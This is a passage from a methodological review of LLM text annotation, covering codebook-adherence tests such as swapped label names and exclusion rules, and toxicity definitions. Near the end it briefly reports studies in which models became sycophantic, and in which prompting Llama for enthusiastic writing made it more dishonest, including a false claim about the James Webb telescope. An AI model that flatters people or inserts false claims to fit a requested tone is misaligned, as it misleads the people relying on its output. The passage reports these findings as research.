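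Majority votes can raise agreement with the models without improving the labels. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* reports that replacing individual coders' labels with the majority label raised alpha with the models by 0.08 on average, but warns that the vote may have overruled defensible minority readings.

A study of TED talks suggests that annotators can share an understanding that differs from an expert's. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, had 24 language students mark sentences that express an evaluation, with two students for each talk. Pairs agreed moderately well on talks about entertainment, with a kappa above 0.5. But when the researchers added a trained linguist's labels for a sample of sentences, agreement on the entertainment talks was only slight. The two results come from different statistics and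 different sets of sentences, so the contrast is only suggestive.

The students also had to choose the type of evaluation based on a sentence's overall meaning, but the guidelines didn't specify whether explicit or implied meaning should take priority. One student read "I think it's been a weird 100 years" as an assessment of a period of time, and another read it as a judgement of people's behaviour. Imamovic and colleagues also attribute some disagreements to fatigue and limited English. A few sentences aren't enough to separate these causes, but each student's labels across many similar sentences could show whether they were following a consistent rule.

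### What disagreement among models adds

Comparing several models shows whether a disagreement with people is limited to one model. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had seven models from different developers score 1,946 earnings calls, in which company managers answer analysts' questions. The models received identical prompts for 13 measures. The average correlation between two models' rankings of the calls was 0.52. It was 0.85 for sentiment, 0.32 for integrity and 0.23 for a measure of how specific the answers were.

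The low figure for specificity is surprising, because that measure had the most explicit rule. The models had to count items such as names, dates and amounts of money, then divide by the total number of words. They were bad at counting words. Some reported about a tenth of the true total, and one reported more than double it. When Boustanifar and Mansouri substituted the correct word counts, the correlation rose from 0.23 to 0.47. Much of the disagreement therefore came from miscounted words rather than the meaning of "specific". The models also counted very different numbers of specific items, with medians from 12 to 100 per call, which may reflect different ideas of what qualifies.

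Differences in meaning are easier to see in the scores for political risk. When Best Buy's managers discussed import tariffs on a call, OpenAI's model scored the call 0.75 and cited the tariffs as the reason. Alibaba's Qwen also mentioned the tariffs in its explanation but scored the call 0 because it didn't count them as political risk. Both models seem to have had the same facts but used different definitions of political risk. However, a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its score, and one example can't show how often this happens.

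If models disagree this much, it makes little sense to speak of "the LLM concept" of political risk. A gap between one model and a crowd may disappear with a different model. Concept divergence becomes more plausible if several models agree with each other, and members of the crowd agree with each other but not with the models. Even then, the models may share a mistake because developers train them on similar text, so high agreement among them doesn't establish validity. The seven models' average sentiment score correlated at only 0.29 with an established measure that counts positive and negative words, though that measure has its own weaknesses.

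The two studies seem to conflict on whether disagreement among models signals an ambiguous text. In the political science tasks, models disagreed on the same texts that people did. Boustanifar and Mansouri found no link between disagreement among models and later disagreement among financial analysts or investors. But analysts can agree on an earnings forecast while interpreting a manager's answers differently. Nobody in that study labelled the calls by hand, so it can't show whether models disagreed where human readers would. The political science result is more relevant to labelling, but disagreement among models is only a reason to have people look at the text.

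### Choosing the next check

Several causes can affect the same set of labels, so it is best to start with the pattern that accounts for the most disagreements.

| Explanation | Expected pattern | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Careless labelling | People disagree even on easy texts and change their answers later | Have the same people relabel a sample |
| Scoring error by the model | The model fails at a step the rules fully specify, such as counting | Test that step separately against known answers |
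| Ambiguous instructions | People and models both split, near the same boundary | Add a rule for that boundary and use new annotators |
| Too little information in the text | People still split after the rules become clearer | Provide more context or allow "can't tell" |
| Subjective question | People repeat their own labels but differ from one another | Decide whether the study needs one standard or a survey of opinions |
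| Wrong annotators | Results change with the group that does the labelling | Find out who did the work and compare groups separately |
| Several concepts in the crowd | Groups of workers each treat one kind of text consistently | Compare the model with each group |
| Concept divergence | People mostly agree, the model is consistent, and they differ on one kind of text | Change the definition in the prompt and see whether the labels change |

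## Testing whether the model follows the definition or the label's name

An ordinary accuracy score can't show whether a model used the definition in its prompt. A codebook normally pairs the label "riot" with a definition of a riot, so a model that reads the definition and a model that only recognises the word will both label most riots correctly. To tell the two models apart, researchers change the instructions so that the name and the definition lead to different labels, and see which one the model follows. Definition adherence is how far the model's labels follow the definition.

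Halterman and Keith developed a set of these tests for codebooks in *Codebook LLMs*. Fonseca and Cohen (2023) had already tried swapped definitions and nonsense names in *Can Large Language Models Follow Concept Annotation Guidelines?*, using sentences from chemistry papers and company reports.

### Codes, swaps and elephants

If a newspaper in Pakistan reports that two large groups of rival students fought in the street, the event counts as a riot under the BFRS codebook.

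The researcher replaces each label's name with a neutral code, such as LABEL_1 for "riot" and LABEL_2 for "assassination", but leaves the definitions alone. The correct answer for a text about a riot is now LABEL_1, which the model can find only through the definitions. If the model labels texts as accurately as before, it can do the task without the names, while a drop in accuracy means the names were helping.

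Tai and Li include this test in their routine check of a codebook. For each category k, they calculate

Δ_k = F1_k (with names) − F1_k (with codes).

A positive value means the model does better when it sees the name. They warn that this alone doesn't make the name bad. The name may just summarize the definition well, and codes are probably harder for anyone to keep track of.

A useful control is to supply meaningless codes without definitions, so that the annotator has no basis for choosing between them. Fonseca and Cohen did this with invented words such as "Snizzlewump". GPT-3.5 declined to label more than half of the sentences, while the open-weight models always picked one of the nonsense words. A label from a model that always picks one is therefore not evidence that it has understood the category.

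*Swapped names.* The real names stay in use, but each moves to another category's definition. Suppose the definition of a riot now appears under "assassination". The model's answer for the student fight could be any of these:

| Answer | What it matches |
|---|---|
| "Assassination" | The definition in the prompt |
| "Riot" | The name's original meaning |
| Another label from the codebook | Neither; the swap may have confused the model, or it may find this text hard anyway |
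| Something else | Nothing in the codebook |

In an *exclusion rule* test, the researcher keeps each name with its definition but adds an arbitrary condition to one category. Halterman and Keith added a note that the category "does not apply if the document discusses an elephant" and added the sentence "And we also support elephants." to the texts. The model labels both the original and the modified texts under each version of the codebook.

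| | Original text | Text with the elephant sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Original codebook | Riot | Riot |
| Codebook with the elephant rule | Riot | Not a riot |

A model that ignores the rule gets three of the four answers right, and so does one that drops the label whenever an elephant appears, even if the codebook has no such rule. A model therefore passes only if all four answers are correct. This test is closer to ordinary codebook work than a swap is, because real entries also contain exceptions, such as the rule about state forces in the BFRS riot entry.

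### Early results

Halterman and Keith used three political codebooks. The Crowd Counting Consortium's has 8 categories of protest event, BFRS has 12 categories of political violence, and the Manifesto Project's has 142 categories of policy statement. They began with four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and, after some basic checks, continued with two, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

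Without additional training, the better model on each dataset reached an F1 of 0.65 for protests, 0.57 for political violence and 0.21 for manifestos. On the BFRS data, both models did poorly on the elephant test and were less accurate with neutral codes or swapped names than with the original labels.

Some individual answers suggest that Mistral relied on the label's name rather than its definition. It labelled one article, which contained the word "rally" in its first sentence, as "rally", although the event fitted the codebook's definition of a demonstration. It also labelled a call for more education funding as support for welfare, although the welfare entry explicitly excludes education. In another experiment, the researchers removed parts of the BFRS codebook one by one. Without the clarifications and examples, Mistral did better with only the label names than with both names and definitions.

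These were small models, and Halterman and Keith expected newer ones to overtake their results. Fonseca and Cohen had already found differences between models when they swapped the definitions of the labels. They scored the models' answers against the original categories, so a model that followed the swapped definitions should have lost accuracy. Llama-2 with 7 or 13 billion parameters lost almost none, which suggests that it ignored the definitions. The 70-billion version, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all lost accuracy. But Falcon, with 180 billion parameters, behaved like the small models, so size alone didn't ensure that a model followed the definitions.

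The result also depends on which labels are swapped. GPT-3.5 followed the definition about 90% of the time when the definition of natural capital was labeled "manufactured", but about 2% of the time when the definition of financial capital was labeled "human". A study that tries only one rearrangement could therefore overestimate or underestimate how often the model follows definitions in general.

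### Ten rearrangements of three codebooks

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tested Mistral-7B on the same three datasets, rearranging the definitions ten times for each. Each time, they moved every definition to a different label, along with its clarifications and examples. They used 1,000 texts per dataset and reduced the manifesto codebook to 49 labels. The table gives the averages.

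| | Protest articles | Reports of political violence | Manifesto sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the reassigned definition | 10.75% | 12.87% | 3.24% |
| Kept the original label | 55.80% | 20.93% | 30.25% |
| Chose another valid label | 32.35% | 65.34% | 57.94% |
| Gave an invalid answer | 1.10% | 0.86% | 8.57% |

Mistral kept the original label more often than it followed the definition in all three datasets. Random labeling would match the reassigned definition about 12.5% of the time with 8 labels, 8.3% with 12 and 2% with 49. Mistral's match rate was close to chance in every dataset, and slightly below it on the protest articles.

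The definitions still affected its answers. With only the names of the BFRS categories in its prompt, Mistral had an F1 of 0.44. After the swaps, it gave the original label to just 21% of the reports. F1 and percentages aren't directly comparable, but a model that ignored the definitions should have kept many more of its labels. The swapped definitions seem to have made Mistral abandon the original answer without making it choose the one they called for. On the protest articles, where names such as "rally" and "march" are already informative, it kept most of its original answers.

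A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, labelled 200 texts per dataset. It followed the new definition in 24.5% of the protest articles and 24.5% of the violence reports, but in none of the manifesto sentences. It kept the original label in 45% to 57% of texts. These figures are only a rough guide because the model was tested on a single rearrangement.

### What fine-tuning teaches

If a model labels poorly, researchers can fine-tune it by training it further on texts that people have labelled. Halterman and Keith included the codebook with every training example. Mistral's F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.82 on political violence, from 0.65 to 0.72 on protests and from 0.15 to 0.38 on manifestos. Llama's scores rose similarly on the first two datasets, but the researchers didn't have enough memory to train it on the third.

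To test whether the models had learned to apply the codebook, Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each dataset and repeated the swaps. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| | Followed the reassigned definition | Kept the original label |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, protest | −3.92 | +10.81 |
| Mistral, political violence | −0.18 | +29.44 |
| Mistral, manifestos | −0.12 | +7.78 |
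| Llama, protest | −2.97 | +9.93 |
| Llama, political violence | +1.15 | +18.96 |
| Llama, manifestos | +1.96 | +4.63 |

In all six cases, fine-tuning improved ordinary accuracy and made the model more likely to keep the original label. Adherence to the definition rose reliably only for Llama on manifestos, and it fell for both models on protests. The other three changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

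This result is to be expected when the name and the definition always agree in training, because the model is rewarded for the usual label and nothing favors the definition over the name. It is not a reason to avoid fine-tuning in a study that keeps its codebook unchanged. A fine-tuned model may even learn decisions that the original coders made but never wrote down.

If researchers revise a definition after fine-tuning a model, the model may keep applying the old one. For example, a model fine-tuned on the Crowd Counting Consortium's older labels might still count labour strikes even if the new codebook excludes them. Mishra and colleagues moved whole definitions between labels but didn't test changes to a category's boundary, so researchers would have to check this case separately.

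### Examples can outweigh definitions

Researchers can also put labelled examples in the prompt, often choosing those most similar to the text being classified. Twenty such examples raised Mistral's F1 on political violence from 0.55 to 0.77. But a simple vote among the labels of those twenty examples, without any language model, reached 0.76. Most of the improvement therefore came from the labels of similar texts and didn't require a better understanding of the codebook.

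Mishra and colleagues then swapped two labels in the examples, such as "protest" and "rally" or "assassination" and "terrorism". They took the texts that the model had previously given either label and counted how many now received the other one.

| | Protest articles | Reports of political violence | Manifesto sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, examples only | 64% | 70% | 45% |
| Mistral-7B, examples and correct codebook | 44% | 65% | 26% |
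| Llama-3.3-70B, examples only | 69% | 89% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, examples and correct codebook | 20% | 79% | 9% |

The codebook made the models, especially the larger one, somewhat less likely to follow the wrong labels in the examples. On political violence, though, both models usually followed those labels even when the prompt included the correct definitions.

Examples can also help a model adopt new definitions. When the researchers swapped two definitions but left the examples unchanged, Mistral's F1 against the new labels was 0.37 on political violence. When they relabelled the examples to match, it rose to 0.74, and Llama's rose from 0.39 to 0.79. Anyone who revises the definitions in a codebook should also relabel the examples.

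Replacing familiar label names with neutral codes helps show whether a model is following the name or the examples. When definitions and examples conflicted, this change raised Mistral's F1 from 0.22 to 0.48 on the protest articles, but only from 0.37 to 0.40 on political violence. The familiar names therefore caused much of the low score on the protest articles, while on political violence the old labels in the examples were enough to keep the score low.

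### A study that seems to disagree

Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, conclude from their swaps that models generally put explicit definitions ahead of what they have learned when the two conflict. They tested GPT-4, Llama-3, Phi-3 and Mistral-7B on four tasks. One was deciding whether a statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the others concerned hate speech, mental wellbeing and fact-checking.

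They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect labels and about 0 for guesses. When the definitions no longer matched the labels' names, GPT-4's MCC fell from 0.83 to 0.74 on the statement task and from 0.42 to 0.27 on hate speech.

These figures can be read in two ways because the paper doesn't state plainly which labels count as correct after a swap. If the correct label is the one now attached to the matching definition, 0.74 means that GPT-4 nearly always followed the swap. But the researchers treat the fall in performance as evidence that models use the definitions, which makes sense only if the original labels still count as correct.

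In that case, the figures support a different conclusion. With three equally common labels, there are five ways to mismatch names and definitions. Three of them leave one label in place, so a model that followed the definitions perfectly would still match a third of the original labels, for an MCC of 0. The other two move every label, for an MCC of −0.5. The average is

(3 × 0 + 2 × (−0.5)) / 5 = −0.2.

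GPT-4's 0.74 is far from −0.2 and close to its usual 0.83. It would have followed the swapped definitions for at most about a tenth of the statement pairs and about three tenths of the hate-speech posts. The definitions had some influence, but GPT-4 usually followed the original labels. On this reading, the results are broadly in line with those of Mishra and colleagues and fit the claim in the paper's abstract that models often fall back on their internal representations.

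Other differences between the studies could still affect the results. Mohammadi and colleagues used only a few labels per task and included GPT-4, while Mishra and colleagues used up to 49 labels and only open-weight models. Some of the 2025 swaps also left one label correct, whereas the 2026 study moved every label.

Mohammadi and colleagues also tried definitions that were themselves wrong. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. GPT-4 scored 0.83 with this correct definition and also with a slightly wrong one, under which the second statement only had to be possibly true. When the definitions contradicted the labels outright, it declined to answer. GPT-4 apparently did not react to the subtler conflict, which is worrying for codebooks because a researcher's definition of protest usually differs from the ordinary one only in details, such as a minimum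 of three people.

### Stronger models

The 2026 swap tests on political codebooks didn't include the strongest models available that year. The closest evidence comes from translation. In *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, Wu, Court and Elsner (2026) gave familiar Mandarin nouns new meanings, for instance by defining the word for "programmer" as "apple", and asked nine models to translate sentences containing them.

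Across all models and prompts, 75% of translations used only the new meaning. The share was higher for rarer words (79%) than for frequent ones (71%), presumably because models have weaker associations with rare words. The larger model in each family used the new meaning more often.

With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.5 followed the prompt almost exactly. It used the new meaning more than 99% of the time under four kinds of prompt, including a plain dictionary entry. When instructed to ignore new definitions, it never used the new meaning alone, but without reasoning it did so 29% of the time.

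Reasoning didn't have this effect on every model. Two Qwen models with reasoning almost always adopted the new meaning, even when the prompt told them to ignore it. They would score as highly as GPT-5.5 on a test that only counts how often a model uses a supplied definition, so it is worth including a prompt where the correct response is to ignore the definition.

These results make it risky to assume that the strongest models would fail a codebook swap as Mistral-7B did. But translating one redefined noun is easier than choosing among a dozen overlapping categories, each with its own exceptions. Wu and colleagues also replaced meanings completely, so their results can't show whether GPT-5.5 would follow a codebook that narrows a term's usual meaning only slightly, for example by excluding crowds of fewer than three people.

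### Is a failed swap evidence of misreading?

A model may fail a swap because it can't use the definitions, or because it can use them but gives more weight to the names. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026), four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters classified how one political actor had treated another, using 15 categories such as "aid", "threaten" and "protest". One codebook had short definitions, and another added examples and rules for difficult cases.

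| | Short codebook | Detailed codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with original names | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| F1 with neutral codes | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| F1 with swapped names | 0.11 | 0.08 |

The models did nearly as well when neutral codes replaced the original label names. With labelled examples but no full definitions, their F1 with codes was only 0.15, so they must have been getting useful information from the definitions. But when the same definitions appeared under the wrong names, the models almost never gave the answer the codebook required. For example, one model labelled a North Korean threat to shell a Christmas tree as "threaten", even though the codebook put the definition of a threat under "aid".

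A failed swap shows that a familiar name can override a definition that conflicts with it, but not that the model misreads the definition when the two agree. People have a similar problem when they try to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in green. They can see the colour, but reading the word interferes with naming it.

The detailed codebook helped in ordinary use. On the full set of 1,033 texts, average F1 was 0.46 with label names alone, 0.57 with the short codebook and 0.63 with the detailed one. But the detailed codebook didn't improve results when codes or swapped names replaced the original labels, so better accuracy with a longer codebook doesn't prove that the model follows the definitions more closely.

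The test prompts may also have caused part of the failure. He, Brandt and colleagues acknowledge that they changed the name at the head of each entry but left old names elsewhere. For example, the definition of a protest now appeared under "mobilize", but the entry for requests still contained an instruction to label demonstrations "protest". A model that followed this instruction would have failed the swap test.

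A swapped codebook needs a careful search for old names in its instructions, cross-references and sample answers, because even one leftover name could affect the model's answers. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B to treat one word as another, such as "letter" as "mouse", and then to complete sentences like "The cat chased the tiny gray ___". Across 870 word pairs, the instruction raised the average probability of the new word from about 0% to 59%. But when a sentence such as "The mouse eats crumbs" came between the instruction and the sentence to be completed, the model again gave the original word the higher probability.

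A weakness of the elephant test is that its rule excludes documents that discuss an elephant, but the added sentence only mentions support for elephants. An annotator could reasonably decide that one stray remark isn't a discussion. Changing the rule to "mentions the word elephant" would remove this ambiguity.

People might resist strange instructions too, and so fail the swap test. A trained coder who found the definition of a riot under "assassination" would probably suspect a printing error and ask a supervisor. If nobody was available, the coder might label riots as "riot", which would count as a failure. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) offer some evidence that people would comply. They found that people faithfully followed deliberately misleading instructions, while the models of the time did not. But misleading task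 instructions are different from a codebook with swapped names, and He, Brandt and colleagues did not compare their models with human coders. Researchers who use a swap test should give the same codebook to a few people and tell both them and the model that the changes are deliberate.

A more realistic test would use two definitions that researchers have adopted for the same name. A model could label the same articles as "protest" or "not protest" twice, once with ACLED's definition and once with the Crowd Counting Consortium's. ACLED counts political crowds that smash windows as riots, while the consortium can count them as protests, so the model's labels should change for these crowds and stay the same for peaceful marches. Trained coders would do the same task, with different people using each definition. If the coders' labels differed between the definitions and the model's did not, this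 would suggest that the model was relying on its own concept of protest. It would be much better evidence of this than the model's refusal to call a riot an assassination.

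## Measuring the model's own concept and how far instructions change it

Researchers can ask a model what a label means before they give it any texts. If its answer differs from the codebook, the model may apply a different concept, and they can test whether a better prompt changes its labels. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) did both in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, using nine models and several datasets of online posts that people had labelled as toxic, hateful or offensive.

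### Comparing explanations with definitions

Each dataset has its own definition. The definition for Fox News comments covers only attacks on someone's identity, such as gender or ethnicity. The one for forum comments covers any rude remark likely to make someone leave a discussion. Casanova and colleagues asked each model to describe in its own words what content qualifies, then measured how close the answer was to the dataset's definition.

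They did this with sentence embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate program computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If each list is pictured as an arrow, the similarity of an explanation **a** and a definition **b** is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖).

The cosine similarity between two texts' embeddings is 1 when their vectors point the same way and near 0 when the texts are unrelated. Casanova and colleagues averaged the results from six embedding programs and called the average "definition-specific familiarity".

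Across the 54 pairings of nine models with six datasets, the correlation between familiarity and accuracy was 0.74 when the prompt contained only the label's name. Much of this correlation came from differences between datasets. For instance, the models' explanations were closest to the dataset's definition for a set of Twitter posts, where accuracy was about 90%, and furthest from it for a set of forum comments, where accuracy was about 70%. The forum comments may simply be harder to label.

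To deal with this, the researchers removed the average differences between datasets, which left a partial correlation of 0.41 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.62). So on the same dataset, models with closer explanations tended to label more accurately, and familiarity accounted for about 17% of the variation in accuracy.

Memorisation of the datasets during training doesn't seem to explain which models did well. The researchers tested this by giving each model the first 40% of a text, asking it to continue, and comparing the result with the real ending. On three measures of similarity, the partial correlation with accuracy was between −0.15 and −0.19. Familiarity also predicted accuracy on two tasks unrelated to toxicity, detecting irony and telling opinions from facts, with a partial correlation of 0.34 over 18 pairs.

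### Reasons to doubt the match

The study is correlational, so it can't show that a closer concept makes a model label data more accurately. A more capable model might both write a more textbook-like explanation and label more accurately, and removing the differences between datasets doesn't rule this out. One analysis allowed for differences between models, and the association stayed positive, but it covered only two models and ten pairs. The researchers tried other versions of the measure and reported the one that correlated most strongly with accuracy, so 0.41 may be somewhat too high.

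Embeddings can also miss the distinctions that matter most in a codebook. "Insults about skill count as toxic" and "insults about skill don't count as toxic" share nearly all their words, so their embeddings may be very similar. The explanations are therefore worth reading as well as scoring.

A model may also fail to follow its own explanation. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. But when the models classified examples of concepts they had defined correctly, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time, compared with half for random guessing. They also failed 40% of the tasks that involved writing or editing an example. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then completed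 a poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

Unlike those concepts, toxicity has no agreed definition. Another test by Mancoridis and colleagues is easier to adapt because it needs no correct answers. They ask a model to write either an example or a non-example of a concept, then ask it in a separate query whether the text is an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and o3-mini less than 2%. A researcher could ask a model to write some messages that barely count as toxic under its own explanation and others that barely don't, and later ask it to label them.

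Research on other kinds of self-description gives more reason for caution. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, the models' answers to a questionnaire about their own behaviour correlated only 0.09 on average with people's ratings of that behaviour. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) found that answers to questions about a specific task predicted what 11 models then did in the same conversation, with an average correlation of 0.40 on three of the four tasks, while answers to questions about broad personality traits predicted almost nothing. For sycophancy, the link disappeared when the questions and the task were in separate conversations.

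A model that has just explained toxicity may label consistently with its explanation only because the explanation is still in the conversation. To find out how it would label otherwise, researchers should ask for the explanation in a separate conversation. It is less clear how specific the question should be. Casanova and colleagues tried a version that mentioned the setting, such as online gaming chat, and asked what doesn't count as toxic, but it predicted accuracy less well than the plain question.

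### How often a better prompt corrects a mistake

The obvious way to correct a model that starts with the wrong concept is to give it the right definition. Casanova and colleagues first had models label 1,000 texts per dataset with only the label's name in the prompt. They then added definitions, examples or both, and counted how many of the original errors disappeared.

The new prompts corrected 34.8% of the errors. The rate ranged from 27.8% for Qwen-2.5-72B to 44.2% for the much smaller Mistral-Small-24B, so larger models weren't necessarily easier to correct. The models had also rated their confidence in each label from 0 to 100. The prompts corrected 51.8% of the errors made with 60% to 70% confidence, but only 20.8% of those made with more than 90%. They also corrected few of the errors made with very low confidence. Many of those texts were single words from game chats, such as "noob",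 which the models had no context to judge.

The 34.8% figure includes prompts with deliberately wrong definitions, so it is not quite the success rate of better prompts. The study's other results imply a rate for correct definitions alone. Adding the dataset's own definition changed 11.3% of the labels and raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0%. Every change to a yes-or-no label either corrects an error or creates one, so about 6.5% of all labels must have changed from wrong to right and 4.8% from right to wrong. The definition therefore corrected about a third of the original errors, close to the overall rate, and introduced errors in about 6% of the labels that had been right.

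The definitions changed a much larger share of the models' wrong labels than of their right ones. But right labels were four times as common, so new errors cancelled most of the benefit. A model that responds strongly to instructions can also lose more correct labels. When Mistral-Small-24B received a definition of hate speech written for Twitter posts, it corrected 73.7% of its errors on the other datasets but changed 21.0% of its correct labels to wrong ones.

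Repeated correction didn't help much either. In a test with six models, the researchers tried to correct a sample of errors by adding examples, then the definition, and finally a request to reconsider. Together, the three steps corrected 18.7% of the errors, and only 8.5% of those made with high confidence. The models could see their earlier answers throughout, which may have made changes less likely.

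Four labelled examples raised average accuracy on the irony and opinion tasks from 65.1% to 78.8%, while a definition raised it only to 68.5%. On the toxicity datasets, four examples added just over one point. A low correction rate for toxicity therefore doesn't mean that prompts will fail on other tasks.

Some of the models' apparent errors may also be mistakes in the human labels. Suppose 6% of the toxicity labels were wrong, the lowest rate that Nahum and colleagues found in their datasets, and the models had labelled those texts correctly. Those wrong labels would account for about 30% of the apparent errors. A model should be confident about many of these texts and keep its answer when it sees the definition, which is the pattern that Casanova and colleagues interpret as stubbornness. They found similar correction rates on a dataset designed to reduce bias in the labels, but less biased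 labels can still be wrong. Experts could settle the question by reviewing a sample of the high-confidence errors without seeing either the human's or the model's label.

### Labels under the wrong definition

Casanova and colleagues also gave the models definitions from other datasets. The second column compares the share of texts that the models marked as toxic, hateful or offensive with the share in the human labels.

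| Definition in the prompt | Share marked, compared with people (points) | Accuracy | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own | Not reported | 82.0% | 88.1% |
| Twitter hate speech (attacks on identity groups) | −12.1 | 78.5% | 88.1% |
| Fox News hate speech (attacks on identity) | −7.2 | 82.6% | 90.6% |
| GameTox toxicity (also insults and threats) | +0.5 | 79.6% | 86.5% |
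| OLID offensive language (also swearing) | +5.1 | 81.9% | 89.1% |
| General toxicity (any rude or disrespectful comment) | +8.8 | 81.1% | 85.0% |
| Gaming toxicity (also sarcasm and veiled insults) | +13.1 | 76.4% | 88.5% |

Narrow definitions made the models mark too few texts and broad ones made them mark too many. Such models often fail when researchers swap label names, but they can evidently respond to a definition that widens or narrows a familiar category.

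The average accuracies with the Fox News definition and with the datasets' own definitions are hard to compare because they cover different datasets. The Fox News definition counts as wrong only on the other four datasets, so its average excludes the Fox News comments, which were among the hardest to label. Leaving those comments out raises the average accuracy of six of the models by almost two points even when the prompt contains no definition, which is more than the Fox News definition's apparent lead of 0.6 points. That lead therefore doesn't show that the people who labelled the texts strayed from the official definitions. The drop to 76.4% with the gaming definition is a fair comparison, since that definition came from outside the five datasets and the models used it on all of them.

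Casanova and colleagues conclude that the choice of definition matters more than the choice of model. They compare a 17-point gap between definitions with an average gap of 5 points between models. But the 17-point gap comes from one dataset, the Fox News comments, where accuracy ranged from 61.6% to 78.4%. Averaged over datasets, the wrong definitions differ by about 6 points, so the two choices seem to matter about equally.

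Most of the nine models are small or mid-sized, and all are now old. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) tested two stronger models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and two older ones. Each model judged the same texts separately by different criteria, including whether the author had harmful intent and whether the text contained usable instructions for causing harm. "How do I kill a person and get away with it?" is unsafe by the first criterion and safe by the second.

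When these two criteria called for different answers, GPT-5.2 got both right for 17% to 53% of the texts, depending on the dataset, and Gemini for 7% to 47%. Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time. The correct answers came from fixed rules applied to GPT-4.1's ratings of each text, so some may be wrong. In a check of 200 texts, the majority vote of five people matched these answers on 84% of the texts for intent and 98% for instructions. Errors in the answers are probably too few to explain such low scores. GPT-5.5 had little trouble using a familiar noun with a new meaning in the translation tests by Wu and colleagues. Distinguishing two related kinds of harm may be harder, though the tests also used different models.

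### Confidence as a warning sign

In the study by Casanova and colleagues, wrong definitions did not reliably lower confidence. Average confidence was 87.0% with only the label's name and between 85.0% and 90.6% with the wrong definitions. The gaming definition lowered accuracy by 5.6 points compared with the correct one but raised confidence by 0.4 points. A model cannot determine which definition the researcher should have chosen, so its confidence can at most reflect how well a text fits the definition it was given.

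A model's confidence also only weakly predicts whether people would agree with its label. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.4, label whether 3,000 tweets were offensive or hateful. The models' confidence matched how often they repeated their own labels more closely than it matched how often people agreed with those labels.

Asking for confidence can change the labels. In the same experiment, it raised the share of tweets marked offensive by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share marked hateful by 1.0 point. Presenting six tweets in one prompt instead of one at a time lowered the average confidence in the offensive-language labels by 6.6 points. A cut-off such as "review everything below 80%" would therefore select different tweets depending on how many were in each prompt.

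Low confidence can still help researchers find texts worth reading, and a clearer prompt is most likely to fix errors made with moderate confidence. But a sample for human review should also include high-confidence labels, since a difference in concepts may appear only among them.

### Comparing how people and models use subjective words

Researchers can also study what a word means to a model without asking the model to explain it. *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt, 2025) examines how words such as "enthusiastic" or "witty" change what a model writes, and whether people would expect those changes.

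They worked with two small open-weight models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Suppose *x* is the plain prompt "write an article about cats" and *o* is what the model writes when asked for an enthusiastic article about cats. The researchers calculated

∇ log p(*o* | *x*),

where p is the probability that the model would write *o* in response to the plain prompt. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, which here is the direction in which to adjust the model's internal representation of the plain prompt to make the enthusiastic article more likely. Averaged over 100 prompts, this direction represents the word's effect on the model's writing. Two words with similar directions should have similar effects.

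The researchers then asked three crowd workers about each pair of words, for example whether they would expect a request for enthusiastic writing to make a text more dishonest. They kept only unanimous answers. A pair was suspicious if the two words' directions were similar but people didn't expect the words to go together.

To check the suspicious pairs, the researchers had the models write new texts or edit existing answers, with and without the first word of each pair. GPT-4 judged whether the first word had made the text fit the second word better. The table compares how often this happened with the rate for pairs that people also found unexpected but that the researchers picked without using the models' directions.

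| | Suspicious pairs | Comparison pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, editing | 85.6% | 43.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, writing | 79.7% | 48.1% |
| Mistral 7B, editing | 71.0% | 44.0% |
| Mistral 7B, writing | 66.5% | 36.6% |

Asking Llama for an enthusiastic article made it more dishonest 97% of the time. One such article, about the James Webb Space Telescope, included the claim that it had found water vapour in the atmosphere of Mars. When Mistral edited its answers to be witty, they became more harassing 78% of the time. The method was less successful at finding the opposite problem, where a word fails to have an effect that people expect. Its predictions of this problem were correct between 28% and 62% of the time, against 7% to 14% for the comparison pairs.

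These percentages measure how often a text became more dishonest or harassing than the plain version, not by how much, so many of the changes may have been slight. GPT-4's judgements seem reasonably sound because, in a sample of 200 comparisons, it agreed with the three human judges on 97% of those where they were unanimous.

The larger limitation for annotation is that Jones and colleagues studied how models write. A model that exaggerates when it tries to sound enthusiastic might still recognise enthusiasm in other people's texts as well as a crowd does. The calculation also requires access to a model's internal workings, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't provide for their main models.

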